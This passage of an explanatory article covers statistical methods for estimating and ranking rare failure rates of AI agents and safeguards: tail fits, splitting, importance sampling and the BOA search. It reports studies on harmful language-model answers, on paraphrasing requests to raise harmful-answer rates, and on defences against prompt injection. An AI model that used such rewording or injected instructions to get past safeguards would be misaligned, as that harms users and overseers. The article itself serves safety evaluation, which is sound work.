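| 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 20 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 1.5% |

Only the evaluation with 200 runs reaches Belzile and Davison's minimum of 20 exceedances, and none comes close to Zhou's minimum of 500. With this threshold, detecting a difference of 0.10 in shape would take about 15,700 runs per safeguard. Counting incidents takes about 10,600 runs to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000, so in that case comparing shapes would require more runs than counting.

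With a fit to 200 runs of safeguard A, one standard error multiplies or divides the estimated incident probability by about 16, according to the large-sample formulas. In roughly one evaluation in five, the fitted curve would end before the cap, and the estimate would be exactly zero even though A is the more dangerous safeguard. Comparing the safeguards' minimum margins directly is simpler, and it gave the right order about nine times in ten with only 100 runs.

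An evaluator who still wants a tail fit can assume a shape instead of estimating it, as the ten-score forecast does, and repeat the calculation for several shapes. The next table shows the results for A and B, using the true average excess below each safeguard's 10th percentile.

| Assumed shape | Incident probability, A | Incident probability, B |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.016% | 0 |
| 0 | 0.13% | 0.002% |
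| +0.2 | 0.25% | 0.03% |
| True value | 0.043% | 0.000005% |

A is more dangerous than B at every shape, but the estimates vary too much to report as incident rates. With 200 runs of each safeguard, the average excess would put A and B in the right order about 99% of the time if the evaluator applies the same shape to both. As with the road designs, the order could be wrong if the true shapes differed, and 20 exceedances would seldom be enough to detect the difference.

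This approach would also fail if the sample included none of the 1% of B's runs that have the currency fault, which has a 13% chance of happening in 200 runs. In theory, the generalised Pareto distribution applies once the threshold is far enough into the tail, but B's extreme tail now consists of runs with the fault. A suitable threshold would have to lie among the runs that went over the cap, and such a sample contains none.

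## Producing the rare failures: splitting, reweighting and search

A tail fit estimates the probability of harm from runs that nearly all stayed safe. An evaluator can instead produce failures deliberately, then correct the estimate for having made them more common. Multilevel splitting restarts the runs that came closest to harm. Importance sampling uses an altered version of the agent that fails more often. A search follows the agent's likely choices branch by branch. All three methods produce actual failures, which an evaluator can use to check a ranking based on margins.

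### Multilevel splitting, step by step

Splitting breaks one rare event into several common ones. Suppose that one run in ten comes within some distance of harm, that one in ten of those comes closer still, and so on for four stages, the last of which is harm itself. The probability of harm is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000, and each factor is large enough to estimate from a few hundred runs.

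For the invoice-paying agent, the procedure could go like this:

1. Run the agent 1,000 times and sort the runs by margin.
2. Keep the 100 runs with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the threshold.
3. Replace the other 900 runs with variations on the ones kept, and accept only variations whose margins are also below the threshold.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the runs are incidents.
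5. Multiply together the shares kept at each stage and the share of incidents in the last.

To make a variation, the evaluator can copy the simulation at the moment its margin first fell below the threshold and continue it with new random numbers. Alternatively, the evaluator can slightly change the random inputs, such as the size of one invoice, and rerun the whole simulation. With this second method, the program accepts changes towards less common inputs less often, so that the runs remain typical of runs with margins that small.

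The table shows the stages for the constructed safeguards A and B, calculated from their true distributions. Margins are in thousands of dollars.

| Stage | Threshold for A | Threshold for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 43% of runs are incidents | 2.4 |
| 5 | – | 1.6 |
| 6 | – | 0.9 |
| 7 | – | 0.2 |
| 8 | – | 48% of runs are incidents |

The estimate for A is 0.1³ × 0.43, or 4.3 in 10,000, and the estimate for B is 0.1⁷ × 0.48, or about 5 in 100 million. Replacing each discarded run with one new run brings the total to 3,700 runs of A and 7,300 of B. If the runs within each stage were independent, the standard errors would be about 17% and 25% of the estimates. Counting incidents would take about 82,000 runs of A and 320 million of B to reach the same precision. In practice, splitting is less precise than this because the new runs resemble the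 ones they came from.

The margin only decides which runs to keep. The estimate needs no assumption about the shape of the tail, because it comes from counting and the last share is based on real incidents. A poor margin makes the search inefficient. If runs with small margins were no more likely than others to end in harm, the evaluator would go through many stages without producing an incident.

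### A driver-assistance system tested in 2019

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, applied splitting to OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI. In each simulation, OpenPilot drove among five other vehicles on a highway for up to 10 seconds, with random weather and random behaviour from the other drivers. The smallest time to collision guided the search, although the paper notes that the minimum distance to any object could be used instead. A simulation counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures include some extremely close calls as well as crashes.

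The estimated failure rate was about 1 in 10,000 simulations, or one failure per 1,250 miles. Norden and colleagues repeated the splitting seven times, starting from 450 simulations each time. For failures this rare, the variance of the estimates was up to ten times lower than with the same number of ordinary simulations. For events more common than about 1 in 1,000, ordinary simulation was more efficient. The reference value is uncertain by about 25%, because it came from about 160,000 ordinary simulations, which would include only about 16 failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

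The failures also revealed their causes. Many happened when direct sunlight or heavy rain affected the camera. In one crash, the vision system correctly reported uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning system did not allow enough for this and accelerated into that car. Testing either system alone would not have exposed the problem.

Norden and colleagues tested only one system, so their results do not show how well splitting ranks two systems. They also trained a model to generate conditions like those in the failures. For the most dangerous events, simulations drawn from this model failed about 1,000 times as often as ordinary ones. A raw count of those failures would greatly exaggerate the risk, so the evaluator has to reweight them.

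### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often one process fails by running another that fails more often. Each failure then counts for less than one, in proportion to how much the change raised its probability. If the evaluator draws k outputs from the altered process, the estimate is

(1/k) × sum of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of output x under the original process and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise.

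For example, suppose a language model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 times, and an altered version makes every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely. The altered version then gives a harmful answer 20% of the time. A sample of 500 answers contains about 100 harmful ones, each with a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is

(1/500) × 100 × (1/2,000) = 0.0001

The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million answers for the same precision, and a direct sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

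This is the ideal case, because every harmful answer has the same weight. Real alterations raise the probability of some harmful answers much more than others. A stronger alteration produces more failures but usually makes the weights more uneven, and a few very large weights can dominate the estimate.

### Rare harmful answers from five language models

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied this method to 313 harmful requests and five openly available models. The altered version of each model gave harmful answers more often, and the program used the degree of alteration that made the estimates vary least. Another model classified each answer as harmful or not.

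The paper first sampled 10,000 answers to each request directly. The table compares these results with those from a single answer, in which the model always chose its most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
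| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The amount of sampling also changed the ranking. With few answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 answers per request, the order reversed.

Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to give similar estimates. For each request, the main comparison used 1,000 answers from the altered model and 10,000 from the original. The paper also reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It shows the errors only in graphs, where most requests lie close to the line of exact agreement.

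That comparison provides little evidence about the rarest failures. It excludes requests for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful, and it is imprecise for those with only one or two. Observing one harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. One of the published estimates is 5 in a trillion, which no direct test could confirm.

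The wording of a request can matter as much as the choice of model. In a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests. With the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases, the figure was 61%. An evaluator who compares safeguards on only one wording of each request may therefore get a precise result that doesn't hold for other wordings.

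A newer method builds the altered model without examples of the failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026) adjusted a model step by step towards a target event while limiting how far it departed from the original. They tested over 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion, on two small models. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Yang and colleagues chose events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, so the results do not show how well the method works for complex harms by agents.

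### Searching an agent's likely runs

A language agent's possible runs form a tree, with a new branch wherever the model could have continued differently. Sampling follows one path at a time and mostly takes the common branches. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a program called BOA to explore the tree systematically.

BOA extends each branch a few words at a time. It tries a wide range of branches at first, then concentrates on those that look most likely to become unsafe. When a branch contains a valid tool call, BOA runs the call in a simulated environment and continues from the result. It drops branches whose probability is too far below that of a typical run of the same length.

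The result is a safety score:

probability of the safe runs within the limit / probability of all runs within the limit

Suppose only three runs are likely enough to be within the limit. Two are safe, with probabilities of 40% and 8%, and one is unsafe, with a probability of 2%. The score is 48/50, or 0.96. The other 50% of the probability belongs to runs that are individually too unlikely to count, and the score does not reflect how many of those are unsafe. So even a perfect score does not give an upper bound on the agent's incident rate.

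Lin and colleagues tested four models on 72 tasks. BOA found unsafe runs on some tasks where the model's single most likely run was safe. On the tasks where all four models passed this single-run test, Llama-3.1-70B had an average score of only 0.88. Lin and colleagues claim that BOA also finds unsafe runs that repeated sampling misses, but they compared it only with single runs. The fair comparison would have been with 10 to 20 ordinary runs, which is about as much text as BOA generated for most of the models. If a task has an 88% chance of a safe run, 20 ordinary runs have a 92% chance of including an unsafe one.

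The scores in the experiments may also differ from the definition above. Lin and colleagues describe them as the fraction of explored runs that were safe. If that fraction does not weight runs by probability, it makes agents look more dangerous than they are, because BOA looks for unsafe branches.

Lin and colleagues used BOA to compare two defences against prompt injection, in which material the agent reads contains hidden instructions. One defence tells the agent not to trust outside instructions, and the other adds general safety rules. The table gives the average scores over seven attacks.

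| Model | No defence | Specific defence | General defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.396 | 0.825 | 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.423 | 0.925 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.803 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.812 | 0.939 | 0.876 |

The specific defence did better on three models and tied on the fourth. Its large advantage on Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest result, since the general defence did slightly worse there than no defence. The gap on Qwen2.5-14B is only about a tenth of one attack, so it is weak evidence. On Qwen2.5-32B, both defences had perfect scores, so the search could not rank them, just as incident counts could not if both were zero. With only seven attacks, the results also depend on which attacks the evaluator chose. When Lin and colleagues reworded the attacks, all four undefended models scored lower and the two weakest swapped ranks.

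### Estimates that are confidently too low

These methods concentrate on failures similar to those they have already found, so they can miss other kinds. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that importance sampling can then give an estimate that is far too low, with a misleadingly small error bar.

Their proof uses a single random input with a normal distribution and failures at both ends. For example, suppose a robot fails if a sideways push is more than 4 standard deviations to the right or more than 3 to the left. The true failure rate is about 1.4 in 1,000, nearly all from pushes to the left. An evaluator who knows only about failures on the right might draw 10,000 pushes from a normal distribution centred 4 standard deviations to the right. The estimate would be about 3 in 100,000, with a standard error of only 2% of that value,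 even though the true rate is 44 times as high.

The sampler would produce a failure on the left about once in 800 billion draws. Such a draw would have a weight of at least 485 million, so the estimate would still be correct on average over endless repetitions. But in any realistic evaluation, all the draws land near the failures the evaluator already knows about. The set of failures then looks smaller than it is, as Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. The standard error is calculated from the same draws, so it cannot reveal the problem.

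In this example, a batch of 3,000 ordinary runs would expose the error, because it would contain about four failures and the estimate predicts 0.1. An evaluator should therefore always compare a reweighted estimate with a batch of ordinary runs. This check works only if the missed failures are common enough to appear in the batch.

Arief and colleagues also measured the effect in a simulation with two failure regions and extremely small probabilities. Importance sampling that had found only one region gave estimates about 50% too low, although its estimated relative error was usually below 5%. Splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Errors of this size would seldom change the order of two safeguards whose risks differ tenfold, but the robot example shows that the error can be much larger when the method misses the more dangerous region.

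Splitting can miss a failure if small changes to the kept runs never lead to it. Suppose safeguard B's currency fault affects one run in 1,000, which makes B about twice as dangerous as A. If variations never turn a domestic invoice into a foreign one, the evaluator will see the fault only if it appears among the first 1,000 runs, and 37% of the time it doesn't. Splitting then estimates B's incident rate at 5 in 100 million and wrongly ranks B as about 9,000 times as safe as A. As with the forecast from ten scores, the method's error has no limit when a failure mode is missing from the initial sample. A first stage of 3,000 runs would reduce the chance of missing the fault to 5%.

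Yang and colleagues report a similar weakness in a method that explores a language model's outputs by making small changes to its text. In their tests, it never produced the target event when the event's probability was below about 1 in 100,000. Their own method limits how strongly it concentrates on the failures it finds, but they acknowledge that they cannot tell from the observed weights whether it has missed others.

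Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of a best estimate. They assume that if some inputs cause a failure, more extreme values of those inputs cause one too. Any inputs less extreme in every respect than those of a known safe run must then also be safe. The method treats all other inputs as a region of possible failure. A neural network simplifies the boundary of this region without excluding any possible failure. The method then finds all the places where the region is most likely to be reached and samples around each.

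In a simulation of one car following another, this method needed about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds to check whether the crash rate was below 1 in 100 million. Arief and colleagues calculate that direct simulation would take 3.7 months. The bound is valid even if the neural network is poor, but it may then be too high to be useful.

The guarantee depends on the assumption about extreme inputs. That assumption would hold for the invoice agent if larger invoices always brought the agent closer to the cap. The currency fault breaks the assumption, because a small foreign invoice can cause an incident when a larger domestic one does not. Requests to a language agent often have no natural order from less to more extreme.

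### Access and computing cost

The choice of method depends largely on what the evaluator can control.

| Method | Access required | Main cost | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | A simulator that can restart from a saved point or rerun with slightly changed inputs, and a margin for every run | Several stages of full runs | Those that small changes to the kept runs do not reach |
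| Importance sampling | The probability of each run under the original and altered versions | Building a suitable altered version | Those that the altered version rarely produces |
| BOA | The model's probabilities for each next word, and an environment that can follow many branches | Generating and judging many partial runs | Those in runs below the probability limit |

Norden and colleagues had to modify OpenPilot before they could test it this way. OpenPilot normally runs its components at the same time, so their order can vary. The modified version runs the control components in a fixed sequence to make results more repeatable.

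Splitting can work even when the agent is a language model on someone else's server. The evaluator can save the conversation and the state of the simulated environment when the margin first drops below a threshold, then run several continuations from that point. This does not require control over the model's randomness. But it helps only if the agent approaches harm gradually, not if a single command does all the damage.

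Importance sampling for language models usually requires the model's weights, which outside evaluators seldom have for commercial systems. Long runs are also difficult, because a run's importance weight is the product of one ratio per word. If every ratio is 1% too high, the importance weight of a 1,000-word run is too high by a factor of about 20,000.

BOA took between two and six minutes per task on Nvidia H100 chips, but the amount of searching varied widely. It generated about 93,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per task for Llama-3.1-8B, which often made invalid tool calls and tried again, but only about 1,100 for Llama-3.1-70B. A low count of unsafe runs could therefore be partly due to a limited search.

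An evaluator comparing safeguards A and B should give both the same budget and check that the method suits both. An altered agent that reproduces most of A's failures but few of B's would make B look safer than it is, even if the evaluator used the same settings for both. The evaluator can build a separate altered agent for each safeguard, then run the inputs that made one safeguard fail against the other to look for failures that the other safeguard's own test missed.
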